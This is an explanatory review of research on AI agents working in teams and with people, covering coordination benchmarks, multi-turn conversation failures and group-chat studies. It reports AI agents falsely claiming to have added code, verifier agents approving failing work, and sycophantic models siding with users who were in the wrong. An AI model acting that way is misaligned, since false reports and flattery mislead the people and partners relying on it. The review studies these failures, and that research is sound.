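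To see how large this coordination gap is, suppose an agent builds any one feature correctly 70% of the time. Working alone, it gets both features right in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of tasks. Two agents who never got in each other's way would also succeed in 49%. If they succeed in only 25%, their coordination failed in about half of the tasks where both would have built a working feature.

The paper's abstract gives an average loss of 30% across all five models, whereas the 50% describes only the three strongest. Both figures are shares of the solo success rate. If three models lost half and the other two lost nothing, the average would be exactly 30%. This reconciles the figures only roughly, because the published average may use a difficulty-adjusted measure that Khatua and colleagues also use to compare models.

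The gap was widest on tasks of medium difficulty. Khatua and colleagues suggest that agents can put effort into coordination when the programming is easy, but have less left for it as the programming gets harder. The gap is small on the hardest tasks for a simpler reason, which is that a model that fails a task alone cannot do worse in a pair.

### Agreeing on where to edit but not on what to build

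Khatua and colleagues also ran the pairs without the message channel, and success rates did not differ significantly, even though agents with the channel had spent up to 20% of their actions on it and, for four of the five models, made significantly fewer conflicting edits.

The content of the messages helps explain this. When an agent sent a plan in its first turn, 29.4% of merges had conflicts, compared with 51.5% otherwise. Pairs that avoided conflicts also named more files and line numbers. Such messages establish where each agent will edit, which is enough to keep their changes from overlapping, but the two pieces of code also have to work together. In one failed run, the agents had agreed on exact line ranges but never discussed which parameter values their code should use.

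To find out why pairs failed, the researchers read 50 failed runs and assigned each a cause.

| Cause | Share of failed runs | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong expectations | 42% | One agent had clearly explained its work, and the other acted as if that work was not happening |
| Broken commitments | 32% | An agent did not do what it had promised, or its promise was impossible to check |
| Poor communication | 26% | An agent left a question unanswered or did not pass on something its partner needed |

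In one exchange, agent A said it would change prompts.py and call a function that agent B was responsible for. B replied with exactly where it would insert its code. The merge still failed because A wrote its part as though B's code would not exist. Another message from B would probably not have helped, since A already had the information and didn't use it.

The percentages are rough, because they come from only 50 runs and because deciding why a run failed takes judgement. The margin of error on the 42% is about 14 percentage points either way, so wrong expectations may not be the most common cause. Khatua and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that training is partly responsible because it teaches models to distrust claims they can't verify, while agents with separate copies of the code have to rely on such claims from each other.

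### Half a map each

A programming task can go wrong in so many ways that it is hard to tell how much the conversation itself hurts performance. *The Collaboration Gap* used a simpler task, a maze on a 6 × 6 grid. Two agents each receive a copy of the map with about half of the squares hidden, but together the copies show every square. The agents must agree on each move, and nobody tells them how to describe a position. If the shortest path has *a* steps and the agents stop *b* steps from the goal, they score (*a* − *b*)/*a*, so stopping two steps short on an eight-step path scores 0.75.

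*The Collaboration Gap* tested 32 models, including GPT-5, o3, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1, along with much smaller ones such as Llama 4 Scout and Command R7B. Each model first worked alone, once with the full map and once with both half-maps. Then it worked with a copy of itself, and each had one half-map.

About half of the models solved the full maps almost perfectly. About a third of them scored lower when they received the map in two halves, and nearly all of them did worse again with a partner. The solo agent had the same two half-maps, so the extra loss comes from having to share the information through conversation. Larger models and those that reason at length before answering tended to do better, but Grok 3, for example, scored below the smaller Grok 3 mini.

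One pair of Grok 3 agents failed to solve a maze because the first wrote positions as (row, column) and the second read them as (column, row). The maze started at (1,1) and ended at (5,5), which mean the same in either order, so the agents agreed on the start and goal and didn't notice the mismatch. They then tried to reconcile their descriptions of two different squares, believing they were the same square.

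The agent that spoke first had a large influence. When o3 worked with the weaker GPT-4.1 mini, the pair averaged 0.77 when o3 opened the conversation and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did. In the paper's example, o3's opening message to a copy of itself defined a coordinate system, gave the starting position and asked for the missing squares. When GPT-4.1 mini opened, o3 partly copied its vaguer style.

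This led to a method called relay inference, in which a strong model starts the conversation and a copy of the weak model then takes its place. A single opening message from o3 substantially raised the scores of pairs of GPT-4.1 mini agents and pairs of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite agents. o3 had seen only half of the map when it wrote the message, so it couldn't have simply given them the route. The longer the two weak agents had already been talking, the less it helped to bring in o3. The method is cheap to run, but the experiment covers only one strong model, two weak ones and one kind of puzzle.

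### Larger teams

Khatua and colleagues tested teams of different sizes on 46 of their tasks. The success rate was 68.6% with two agents, 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. These tasks must have been easier than most, since the leading pairs passed only about 25% of tasks overall.

Some of this decline may have nothing to do with coordination. If each extra agent brings an extra feature, as in the two-agent design, more features have to work. A success rate of 68.6% on two features corresponds to about 83% per feature, which would give 57% for three features and 47% for four. The observed rates are well below that. But the number of pairs of features that have to fit together also rises, from one to three to six, so success should fall more steeply if each pair has its own chance of a mismatch.

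The decline was much smaller in *CoCoBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 897 household tasks in which two to four simulated robots sort objects, share a single knife or pass things along through an intermediate table. Averaged over 11 models, success fell from 48.8% with two robots to 45.8% with three and 43.1% with four. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 stayed fairly steady, while InternVL3.5-8B fell from 16.9% with two robots to 7.7% with four.

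The two results are not fully comparable because, in the main CoCoBench test, one model received every robot's observations and chose all of their actions, so the robots never had to inform or persuade each other. Chen and colleagues also tested separate decision-makers on a subset of 240 tasks with four of the models. Central planning succeeded in 48.0% of cases, separate agents with a message channel in 39.6%, and separate agents without one in 36.7%. Messages therefore closed only about a quarter of the gap between separate agents without a channel and central planning. The advantage of central planning fits the earlier argument for a coordinator who keeps track of the whole team, although the central model here chose every action rather than only assigning roles.

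An extra member can also harm a team just by talking. Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) built the decision problems in *TeamGym* from contracts, company filings, medical papers and code. For most problems, they identified a minimal set of facts needed to reach the right answer. They tested eight models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. Teams whose members held one fact each succeeded 22.9 percentage points less often than a single model with all the facts. Their success rate fell by another 19.9 points when the members had to find their facts in the source documents.

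In one experiment on 44 tax problems, some team members held none of the necessary facts. Teams succeeded 69.9% of the time when these members had no documents to read, but only 21.2% of the time when they had documents and reported on them. When the researchers deleted only those members' messages and had the model make the final decision again, success returned to 68.9%. Because the experiment changed one thing at a time, it is better evidence about a cause than reading failed runs, but it doesn't show whether the messages misled the decision-maker or just made the useful facts harder to find.

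### Who gains from a team

Teams don't always do worse. *TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) divides each task among three agents. A planner reads the full requirements but can't touch the code, an executor edits the code but receives only a short brief, and a verifier checks the result and passes or fails it. The operating system enforces these limits, so no agent can do another's job.

Kim and colleagues compared 13 models, alone and in teams, on 90 tasks. Working in a team raised the score of Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 20.0 percentage points, Claude Haiku 4.5 by 16.7, GPT-5.4 by 15.6 and Gemini 3 Flash by 12.2. Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest model, rose only from 35.6% to 37.8%, while GPT-5.4 mini and Gemma 4 31B lost about 5 points each. The Qwen 3 models and gpt-oss-20b, which had the lowest scores alone, did even worse in teams, mostly because they misused their tools or reached their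 limits on text length.

The same pattern appeared across tasks. On 155 tasks with Gemini 3 Flash, the team scored 15.7 points higher than the solo agent on the fifth of tasks where the solo agent scored lowest, and 6.8 to 10.1 points lower on the three-fifths where the solo agent scored highest. The average gain of half a point was not significant. Some of this contrast would appear even if teams made no difference, because a solo agent's best results include some lucky runs and its worst include some unlucky ones. A second set of solo runs would show how much of the contrast is due to luck.

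The verifier was a weak point. In a separate set of runs that mixed models from three companies, verifiers approved 49% of the submissions that failed the automatic tests, or 22% on a stricter count that includes runs with no verdict. In the 155-task experiment, removing the verifier raised the average score by 5.5 points. Information also got lost between the planner and the executor. The planner's messages contained 79% of the critical terms in the requirements, but only 24% appeared in the executor's work.

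### A teammate who causes trouble

In CooperBench and the mazes, both agents can make mistakes, so it is hard to say which one was the poor teammate. Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026) gave every model the same difficult partner in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*. Their Collaborative Intelligence Benchmark has 240 tasks, drawn from accident reports, clinical cases, negotiations and existing tests. The difficult partner follows a branching script and creates a specific problem. A model first does the task alone with all the facts, then in a team where nothing goes wrong, and then with the difficult partner. Only tasks that the model solved alone count towards its score.

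The researchers tested 18 models. Eleven were closed: Gemini 4 Argon, Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Grok 4.7 and Mistral Large 4. The other seven were open-weight models, which anyone can download: Kimi K3.1 Pro, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.3, Nemotron 3 Ultra and gpt-oss-120b.

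The table averages the published scores, out of 100, for the seven open-weight models and for the five that Wu and colleagues call frontier models (Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon).

| What the teammate does or the team needs | Frontier models | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Hides a bad result and wants the model to go along | 100 | 78 |
| Pushes for an unsafe shortcut | 96 | 75 |
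| Holds a key fact without seeing that it matters | 88 | 30 |
| Gets absorbed in a minor problem near a deadline | 83 | 53 |
| Hands over work that contains cheating or a false record | 81 | 45 |
| Needs help that nobody has asked for | 73 | 16 |
| Gets upset and withdraws, taking a key fact along | 45 | 9 |
| Presses for a worse deal and threatens to leave | 16 | 25 |

In teams where nothing went wrong, the frontier models passed about 96% to 98% of the tasks they could solve alone. This is a much smaller drop than the halving in CooperBench, but the tasks are different, so the difference can't be attributed entirely to newer models. The troublesome teammate lowered every model's score by at least 20 points. Gemini 4 Argon had the highest overall score, 76.6, or 82.2 when it reasoned for longer.

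Even capable models can go wrong in the negotiations. Working alone, the frontier models always found the split worth most to the whole team. They found it 84% of the time with a cooperative teammate, but 14% of the time with one who pushed and threatened to leave. In 99% of the runs with the pushy teammate they asked about the teammate's needs, yet in 81% they accepted the teammate's weaker offer. The loss was usually small, since the deals still reached 95% of the best possible total on average. In terms of the three failures described at the start, these models detected the change in their partner but responded badly. When a colleague needed help but hadn't asked for it, the models mostly failed to detect the problem, and never mentioned it.

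### Promises a partner can check

CooperBench describes a failed run in which an agent promised to add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported that it had done so, but the merged code didn't contain the check. The agent's partner had relied on the promise and had no way to verify it.

A checkable commitment is a promise that the partner can verify without seeing the rest of the work. An agent might paste the exact first line of a function it is writing, including the function's name and inputs, or agree on exactly where the partner's code will go. Both agents can then test the combined code before either declares it finished. Khatua and colleagues found commitments this specific in some successful runs and rarely in failed ones. This correlation may not be causal, since the agents that wrote precise promises may also have been the ones that understood the task.

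Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RELIC*, come closer to an experiment. In their system, agents that keep running into the same problem can propose a rule, such as requiring a review before anyone changes a shared interface. The rule states who must do what and what evidence they must show, such as current test results. Once the rule is validated and approved, the software that runs the team applies it to later work. The rule is attached to a role, so it also applies to any new agent that takes over that role.

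Du and colleagues' main study tested GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on ten software projects. They grouped each project's requirements into sets and counted a set as complete only if every test in it passed. Relic teams completed 19.8% of the sets, and teams with the same structure but without Relic's rules completed 14.1%. A single agent completed 8.2% but used less than half as much text as the Relic team, so the team's lead over it partly reflects the extra text.

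Another experiment compared giving agents rules as written text with enforcing the rules in software. New GPT-5.6 Terra agents scored 25.4% on a measure of correct program behaviour with no inherited rules, 34.6% with the rules as text, and 41.2% with the same rules enforced. Enforcement raised the score by about 7 points over written rules, but it also changed which jobs the agents did first, so checking the rules alone may not explain the whole gain.

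On CooperBench, Relic passed 371 of 469 tasks, or 79.1%, after Du and colleagues excluded 183 tasks as broken. The difference between this rate and the original pairs' 25% does not measure progress in coordination. If none of the excluded tasks was passable, removing them would raise the pairs' 25% to about 35% and raise the solo rate in the same proportion, so the coordination gap would remain the same share of the solo rate.

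The fairer comparison uses 47 tasks that a single agent and a Relic pair both attempted using the same model. The pair passed 28 and the single agent passed 26. Du and colleagues describe this as a reversal of the coordination gap, but a two-task lead could easily be chance. The result is encouraging because a pair with half the single agent's pass rate would have passed only about 13. It supports the claim that the gap can close on these tasks, but not yet the claim that a pair does better than a single agent.

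### Better models or better organisation

The evidence for organisation is more direct, because researchers can keep the model the same and change how the team works. In such comparisons, central planning and enforced rules both raised scores, and Relic outperformed the team without rules with all three models. Relay inference, however, changes both the organisation and the model, because a stronger model opens the conversation. Adding structure also isn't enough by itself. The verifier agents in TeamBench approved about half of the failures, so a test that fails when the code is wrong is a better check.

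Comparisons between models are harder to interpret, because a stronger model is usually better at the task as well as at teamwork. Wu and colleagues therefore count only tasks that the model solved alone. Strong models clearly did better on most kinds of teamwork, but models with almost the same general capability still differed by up to 11 points. Longer reasoning raised the scores of five of six models by 2.7 to 5.7 points and lowered the sixth's. It also made models give in more often in the negotiations, so more capability doesn't improve every part of teamwork.

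Developers can also train a model for teamwork. Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, by rewarding it only for the quality of the team's final decision. In teams working on contracts, the trained coordinator questioned every member in 100% of cases, up from 80.6% before training, and the average score rose from 12.0% to 22.4%. On merger agreements, which were not in the training data, the coordinator still questioned everyone, but the score rose only from 5.1% to 5.6%. In a second experiment, however, agents trained on two sets of financial problems improved from 33.5% to 41.1% on new problems from one of the sets. The new problems needed teams of four, while the training problems from that set had used only teams of two or three.

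Added rules and better models both seem necessary. Rules can make an agent show its work, but they can't make it detect that its partner needs help. A better model may detect this more often but still lack access to its partner's code. Separating the two effects would require running older and newer models on the same tasks, alone and in pairs, with and without the added rules.

### From agents to people

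Khatua and colleagues theorise that agents need the same basic abilities to cooperate with people as with each other. If they are right, CooperBench would be an inexpensive way to predict how well a model will work with a human colleague. The study can't confirm the theory, because no people took part.

An agent that ignores what its partner has clearly said, or claims to have written code that it didn't, would probably do the same with a human partner. Other failures depend on both partners. When one agent asked which approach its partner preferred and got no answer, both continued with assumptions that might not match. A person could ask again or insist on seeing the code, and in the earlier experiments, people learned to work around a rigid partner.

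CooperBench also has no human pairs for comparison. Khatua and colleagues contrast their agents with human teams, which they say usually become more productive as they grow. But two programmers who could exchange messages but not see each other's code might also struggle. In a small study by Kim and colleagues, teams of three people worked under the same restrictions as the agents in TeamBench. In 14 of 32 questionnaires, they named information missing across roles as a main cause of failure, second only to time pressure. So some of the loss may come from dividing information among teammates, whether they are people or agents.

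In the same study, 17 sessions that teamed one person with two agents went differently from those with only agents or only people. The typical mixed session lasted 3 minutes and had two recorded actions, compared with 26 minutes and 39 actions for three people. The verifier approved the work in 16 of the 17 mixed sessions. Kim and colleagues compare this with the agents' tendency to approve bad work, but a test with only agents can't reveal hasty approval by a person. With 40 sessions in total and 18 participants, the study is too small to compare success rates with any confidence.

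The Collaborative Intelligence Benchmark is a little closer to working with real colleagues, because many of its scripts follow records of what people did in accidents, hospitals and negotiations. But a script can't show a person learning or losing patience in ways its writers didn't foresee. Wu and colleagues compared models' performance on six tasks with results from earlier human studies. This shows how models and people each perform in similar situations, but not how they perform together.

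A direct test would pair the same models with agents and then with people, on the same tasks, and check whether their ranking changes. Evidence from games is discouraging. In the Hanabi trial with 241 people, an agent's score with unrelated agents had almost no correlation with how people rated its teamwork. Those agents couldn't talk, so the correlation may be stronger for language models.

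## Studies of language models working with people

In the Hanabi and Overcooked trials, a player mostly had to infer what the partner wanted by watching its moves. Someone working with a language model can say what they want and correct its mistakes. But people rarely mention everything at the start, so how well the work goes depends a lot on how the model handles requirements they haven't mentioned yet.

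### How a model adapts within a conversation

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To choose each token, the network takes the whole conversation so far as its input and gives a probability to every possible next token. Write θ for the weights, x₁, x₂ and x₃ for the user's messages, and y₁, y₂ and y₃ for the model's replies. The model draws its third reply from the distribution

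p_θ(y₃ | x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, x₃).

A language model's weights are the same for every user and every turn. If a user mentions in their second message that they are vegetarian, later recipes change because the input now includes that message.

The input also includes the model's own replies. If the model assumed in y₁ that the user was cooking for four, that assumption stays in the input at every later turn alongside the user's request, even if the user corrects it. The model then has to give the correction more weight than its own earlier text.

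Training can make such assumptions more common. After a model has learned to predict ordinary text, developers usually train it further by rewarding good replies. If they score each reply separately, a question gets very little reward because it doesn't answer anything. Suppose a request could mean two things and the model's best guess is right 60% of the time. Guessing then scores 0.6 on average and asking scores 0. If developers instead score the whole conversation and subtract 0.1 for each extra exchange, asking first scores 0.9.

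The user can also correct a wrong guess. If the model recovers from a correction with probability r, guessing first earns 0.6 + 0.4(r − 0.1), which is more than 0.9 only when r is above 0.85. So guessing first makes sense only for a model that recovers well from its mistakes.

### Instructions given in pieces

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested how well models recover. They split each of 600 complete instructions from existing tests into pieces called shards. One instruction asks how long it will take a boy named Jay to have 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. The first shard asks only how long until Jay is ready for the snowball fight. Later shards add the rate of 20 an hour, the target of 60 and the melting. A model that answers before it is told about the melting will answer 3 hours. The correct answer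 is 5 hours, because 8 snowballs melt every hour, leaving a gain of 12.

A second language model, GPT-4o-mini, played the user. It had all the shards, revealed at most one per turn and reworded each to fit the conversation. The conversation ended when the tested model gave a correct answer or the user had no shards left. Earlier wrong answers carried no direct penalty, so the scoring, if anything, favoured guessing.

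The researchers ran 15 models on six kinds of task, ten times per instruction. Each model also received the original instruction in full and, as a control, all the shards in a single message. These are the average scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models in the test:

| Task | Full instruction | All shards in one message | Shards over several turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a Python function | 97.4 | 95.7 | 68.1 |
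| Write a database query | 97.3 | 94.9 | 43.8 |
| Call software tools | 97.8 | 98.1 | 36.3 |
| Solve a maths word problem | 90.2 | 89.3 | 64.3 |
| Write a caption for a table | 54.8 | 56.9 | 46.2 |
| Summarise about 20 documents | 31.2 | 31.8 | 24.9 |

Across all models and tasks, scores were 39% lower when models received the instruction in shards over several turns than when they received it whole. When all the shards came in one message, models kept about 95% of their full-instruction score, so splitting the instruction lost little information. Strong models lost about as large a share of their scores as weak ones. The two models that reason at length before answering, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others. Their replies were about a third longer, and Laban and colleagues found that longer replies tend to contain more assumptions.

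The paper divides the fall into a loss of aptitude and a loss of reliability. For each instruction, aptitude is the 90th percentile of the ten scores, roughly what the model achieves on a good run. Unreliability is the gap between the 90th percentile and the 10th, or between a good run and a bad one. When the instructions came in pieces, aptitude fell by an average of 16% and unreliability rose by 112%, leaving a gap of about 50 points between good and bad runs on the same instruction.

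Laban and colleagues conclude that models mostly lose reliability. Their method of measurement makes this almost inevitable on four of the six tasks, where an answer scores either 0 or 100. Under the usual percentile formula, an instruction that a model solves in two to eight of its ten runs has both an aptitude and an unreliability of 100. A fall from ten successes to five would count entirely as lost reliability, and a fall from eight to two wouldn't change either measure. The result does show that the models could still do most of the tasks on a lucky run. But a user who has one conversation can't pick the lucky run, so the average better predicts what they will get.

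Minimizing the randomness in GPT-4o's choice of tokens cut its unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8 when it received all its instructions at once, but only from 41.0 to 31.8 when they came in pieces. A likely reason is that a small difference in an early reply changes the rest of the conversation, much as a small error compounds when an agent copies an expert.

### The weight of the model's own earlier replies

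Laban and colleagues attribute the failures to several behaviors. Models offer full answers too early, fill in missing details with assumptions, and then build on those answers even when new information contradicts them. They also rely too heavily on the first and last messages and too little on the ones in between.

One experiment helps to separate the effect of the model's earlier replies from forgetting. After the last shard, the simulated user repeated every shard in one message, and the model tried again.

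| Condition | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| All shards in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| Shards over several turns | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| Shards over several turns, then all repeated at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| All earlier shards repeated at every turn | 61.8 | 65.3 |

The final message contained the same information as the single message in the first row, yet GPT-4o scored 14 points lower with it and GPT-4o-mini 18 points lower. The only difference was the earlier conversation. The user's part of that conversation was accurate, so the model's own replies are the most likely cause. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) keeps the user's messages from a finished conversation and examines how much of the model's later behaviour comes from its own accumulated replies.

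A user whose conversation has gone wrong would do better to collect everything they have said into one message and start a new conversation with it. Splitting the instruction into fewer pieces is not enough. When Laban and colleagues varied the number of pieces from one to eight for 31 instructions, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini had the same trouble whenever there were two or more.

### Has the effect shrunk?

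The 15 models date from 2024 and 2025, and developers have since replaced most of them. Work from 2026 has concentrated on fixing the problem. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) attributes the loss in performance to a mismatch between what the user expresses and how the model interprets it, rather than to a lack of ability. Rewriting the user's input before it reached the model recovered a substantial part of the loss in a range of models. This fits the original results, since the models could often do the same tasks on a good run.

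*Found in Conversation* (2026) changes the model instead, training it to hold back while information is missing and then, at the last turn, to answer as it would if everything had come in one message. The only examples of good answers the training needs are the model's own single-message answers. In tests on five models, including two small Llama models, this largely closed the gap between multi-turn and single-message performance. However, Llama-3.2-3B got worse at the single-message version after training, which accounts for part of the narrowing in that model.

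These repairs suggest that training causes the problem and that developers can fix it. It's unclear whether the effect has shrunk in the systems most people use, because the repairs don't show how much the leading models of 2026 lose without help. Greater general ability is weak evidence that it has, because in 2025 stronger models lost about as much as weaker ones.

### When the user has to act

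In Laban's experiment the user only supplied information, but often the user also has to do something. *τ²-Bench* (Barres and Dong, 2025) tests this situation with a simulated customer who reports a fault to a telephone company. The agent can use the company's systems, while the customer can check and change the phone, for example by turning off aeroplane mode. Neither can see everything, and fixing the fault may require both of them to act.

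As a control, the test includes a "no-user" version in which the agent operates all the tools itself, so it must make the same diagnosis but doesn't have to guide anyone. Performance dropped significantly when the agent had to work through the customer. Like the coordination gap between two programming agents, this drop measures the effect of working with a partner separately from the difficulty of the task.

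Scores on the telephone tasks then rose quickly. In August 2025, two months after the test came out, OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5 for developers reported a score of 97% and noted that no model in the original publication had scored above 49%. Although this is a company's own figure on a public test, it shows that one kind of multi-turn failure can largely disappear within one generation of models, at least with a simulated customer who follows instructions and reports the results.

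### When the user has to decide

A program can check whether a phone has been fixed, but the quality of a holiday plan depends on preferences that the user may not state, or may not have until they see a draft. *Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) introduced a framework for tasks like holiday planning, in which the person and the agent share a workspace and can each act or send a message at any time. The three tasks were planning a trip, analysing a table of data and writing the related-work section of a research paper. The researchers ran them with real people and with users simulated by a language model.

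Real users preferred the results of collaborative agents to those of fully autonomous ones in 86% of comparisons for travel planning, 74% for data analysis and 66% for writing related-work sections. These rates count only sessions that delivered a finished result. If the worst sessions failed before that point, the rates overstate what a user could expect when starting a session.

The most common failures were in communication, such as an agent going ahead without telling the user what it was doing or without asking about a choice that was the user's to make. Agents also often lacked awareness of the situation, for example by overlooking something the user had already said. A more capable planner wouldn't necessarily fix either problem.

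The company Skillprint (2026) reported in an unreviewed press release that all-human teams won a cooperative platform game 84% of the time, while all-AI teams won 14% of the time.

### Training for the whole conversation

*CollabLLM* (2025), by Shirley Wu, Michel Galley and colleagues, changes the reward that can make guessing pay. Their method judges a reply by the conversation that it leads to:

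1. At some point in a conversation, the model writes several possible replies.
2. For each one, a simulated user responds and the conversation runs on for a few more turns.
3. A program scores each resulting conversation and averages the scores for each reply.
4. Training makes the replies with the highest averages more likely.

In simplified form, the value of a reply is

V(reply) = E[task score + interactivity − length penalty],

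where E is the average over the simulated continuations. The task score measures how good the final document, program or answer is. Another language model rates interactivity, which is roughly how well the model engages the user, and the penalty discourages conversations that take up too much text. In the earlier example, a clarifying question that earned 0 as a single reply would now get credit for the good answer it made possible. The method has no rule that tells the model to ask questions. It asks when its simulated conversations suggest that asking pays.

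On three tasks with simulated users, models trained with CollabLLM scored an average of 18.5% higher on task performance and 46.3% higher on interactivity than the comparison models. The researchers then ran a trial in which 201 people wrote documents with a model's help. With CollabLLM, satisfaction was 17.6% higher and people spent 10.4% less time. The time saving matters because a model that asks many questions could easily take up more time than it saves.

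The trial is good evidence that training with simulated users can carry over to real ones. But it was narrower than the simulations because it tested only document writing, and most people are happy to answer questions about what they want in a document. Someone who needs a quick database query might be less patient.

### What simulated users leave out

Researchers disagree about which way simulated users bias the results. Laban and colleagues think their simulated user made the problem look smaller than it is, because it always supplied everything the task required by the end and hardly ever strayed from the subject. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* argues that the simulated user made the problem look bigger, because it is passive and doesn't object when the model makes a wrong assumption. A real person who asked about Jay's snowballs and got the answer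 "3 hours" might well reply that the model had forgotten about the melting.

Both points seem right, but they have opposite effects, and which matters more will depend on the person. An expert will spot a wrong assumption early, while a beginner may not know that anything is missing and will accept the answer. The simulated user falls between the two, because it has every requirement but doesn't insist on any of them.

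A simulated user can follow its instructions perfectly and still behave unlike a person, which is a bigger concern than simulator errors. Laban and colleagues read several hundred conversations and found that mistakes in their automatic components had disadvantaged the tested model in under 2% of them. But their simulated user had a complete and fixed request from the beginning. Real users change their minds, discover what they want by seeing what they don't want, and sometimes give up. A real telephone customer may misread the screen, or say that they restarted the phone when they only locked it.

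A model trained with simulated users faces a partner shift when it works with real people. If the simulated user is always willing to answer questions, training gives the model no incentive to learn when to stop asking. More varied training partners would probably help, as in Overcooked.

### A group member that talks too much

With a single user, a model only has to decide what to say, but in a group it also has to judge how much to say and when to let the others talk to each other. Researchers at the University of California, Irvine, have studied this in two experiments with students in text chats.

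In the first, Choi, Samadi and colleagues (2025), in *Read the Room or Lead the Room*, compared 37 groups of three students with 37 groups of two students and GPT-4. Each group had 20 minutes to rank 15 salvaged items by their importance for survival, either on the Moon or in a cold wilderness. The instructions told GPT-4 to make short, natural replies, but its messages averaged about 31 words and the students' 8 or 9. (The paper's table assigns the 31-word average to the students who worked with the AI. Its text and its significance tests make sense only if the figure belongs to the AI.)

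GPT-4 sent an average of 23 messages per session, and each of its student partners sent about 17. It wrote 40% of the messages and roughly 70% of the words, estimated by multiplying average message counts by average message lengths. Its messages were also more repetitive than the students' and contained less new information.

Nia Nixon, Jaeyoon Choi and colleagues published the second experiment, *The Social Cost of an AI Teammate*, in July 2026. According to SmarterArticles' *The Loudest Voice in the Room* (2026), 80 students worked in 33 groups for about 18 minutes. Each group had to decide whether to send a rescue team after a climber stranded in a storm, and learned halfway through that he had ignored weather warnings. Seventeen groups had three students, and the other 16 had two students and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which played a peer called "Clever Lamarr". Graffius (2026), in *A Critical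 Analysis of "The Social Cost of an AI Teammate"*, adds that the researchers limited the model to 50 tokens per message so it couldn't dominate by writing at length. It was still the most talkative member in each of its 16 groups.

The researchers also used a program to compare the content of the students' messages over time. They measured responsivity, which is how much a student picks up on what teammates have said, and social impact, which is how much teammates pick up on what that student has said. After the chat, students rated how much they felt they belonged.

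| Average per student | Groups with the AI | All-human groups |
|---|---|---|
| Responsivity | 0.065 | 0.098 |
| Social impact | 0.068 | 0.099 |
| Feeling of belonging | 4.58 | 5.27 |

The first two differences were significant. The difference in belonging was borderline after a correction for the number of tests. Students in the AI groups also felt that influence was less equally shared, and this difference was significant.

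SmarterArticles finds it telling that each student participated less in the AI groups, even though those groups had one fewer student to share the conversation. This may only reflect how participation was scored. In the 2025 experiment, the participation score averaged zero in all-human groups, which suggests that it measures the distance from an equal share. If the later study used the score in the same way, the students' average must fall below zero whenever the AI contributes more than an equal share, no matter how much the students write.

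The lower responsivity is harder to explain away, but it didn't appear in the 2025 experiment. Students who worked with GPT-4 in that experiment averaged 0.092 and those in all-human groups averaged 0.08, a difference that wasn't significant. The two experiments used different models and tasks, and discussing a moral question may depend more on people answering each other than a ranking exercise does. One positive result and one null result from the same laboratory don't justify a general claim that an AI member makes people less responsive.

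The AI groups contained two students and the others three, so some of the difference could also come from having fewer people. A third condition with two students and no AI would have helped to separate this effect from the AI's.

In the study's AI groups, students felt less valued the more of the conversation the model took up, with a correlation of −0.52. With only 16 groups, the true correlation could be anywhere between about −0.8 and almost zero. Graffius also points out that the researchers never varied how much the model talked, so it might have talked more in groups where the students were already quiet and uncomfortable. Researchers could test whether the model's talking made students feel less valued by putting the same model in every group and limiting its share of the messages in half of them.

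The evidence about the model is firmer. It came first in all 16 groups, which would be surprising if it had been leaving room for students who had something to say. The two experiments also show that neither an instruction to be brief nor a limit on message length is enough, because GPT-4 didn't follow the instruction and a length limit doesn't stop a model from speaking too often. Software that counts each member's messages could hold the model back when it passes its share, but a good teammate would sometimes need to speak more than that.

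There is some evidence from other research that an AI member can change how people treat each other. *AI's Social Forcefield* (2024) describes two randomised experiments in which hearing or reading AI-generated language affected how team members spoke, what they paid attention to and how they related to each other. In the first, 20 teams of three or four people worked for 40 minutes with a voice assistant. We can learn little from any of these studies about teams with a shared history, where people already know whose turn it is to speak.

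### Agreeing with a partner is not adapting to one

A language model can adapt to a user's needs by asking what they want and then providing it. If it changes its judgement because the user would like a different one, it is only agreeing with them. These can look the same in a transcript because both bring the reply closer to what the user wants. For example, if a beginner and an expert each show a model the same faulty program, the beginner should get a fuller explanation, but the model should judge the program faulty in both cases, even if the user is proud of it.

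Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured agreement of this second kind. They found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The test material, described in The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*, included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. One person had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins. GPT-4o called their intention to clean up "commendable" and expressed regret about the lack of bins.

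A Reddit community can be harsh, and its verdict doesn't prove who was right. But the models also endorsed 47% of a set of clearly harmful actions, such as forging a signature. The models tested included GPT-4o and GPT-5, and newer models may have different rates.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model over eight rounds. People preferred the agreeable models, but after a single conversation with one, they were up to 28% less willing to apologise or try to resolve the conflict. Giving the model a neutral, machine-like tone made no difference, nor did telling people that the reply came from an AI.

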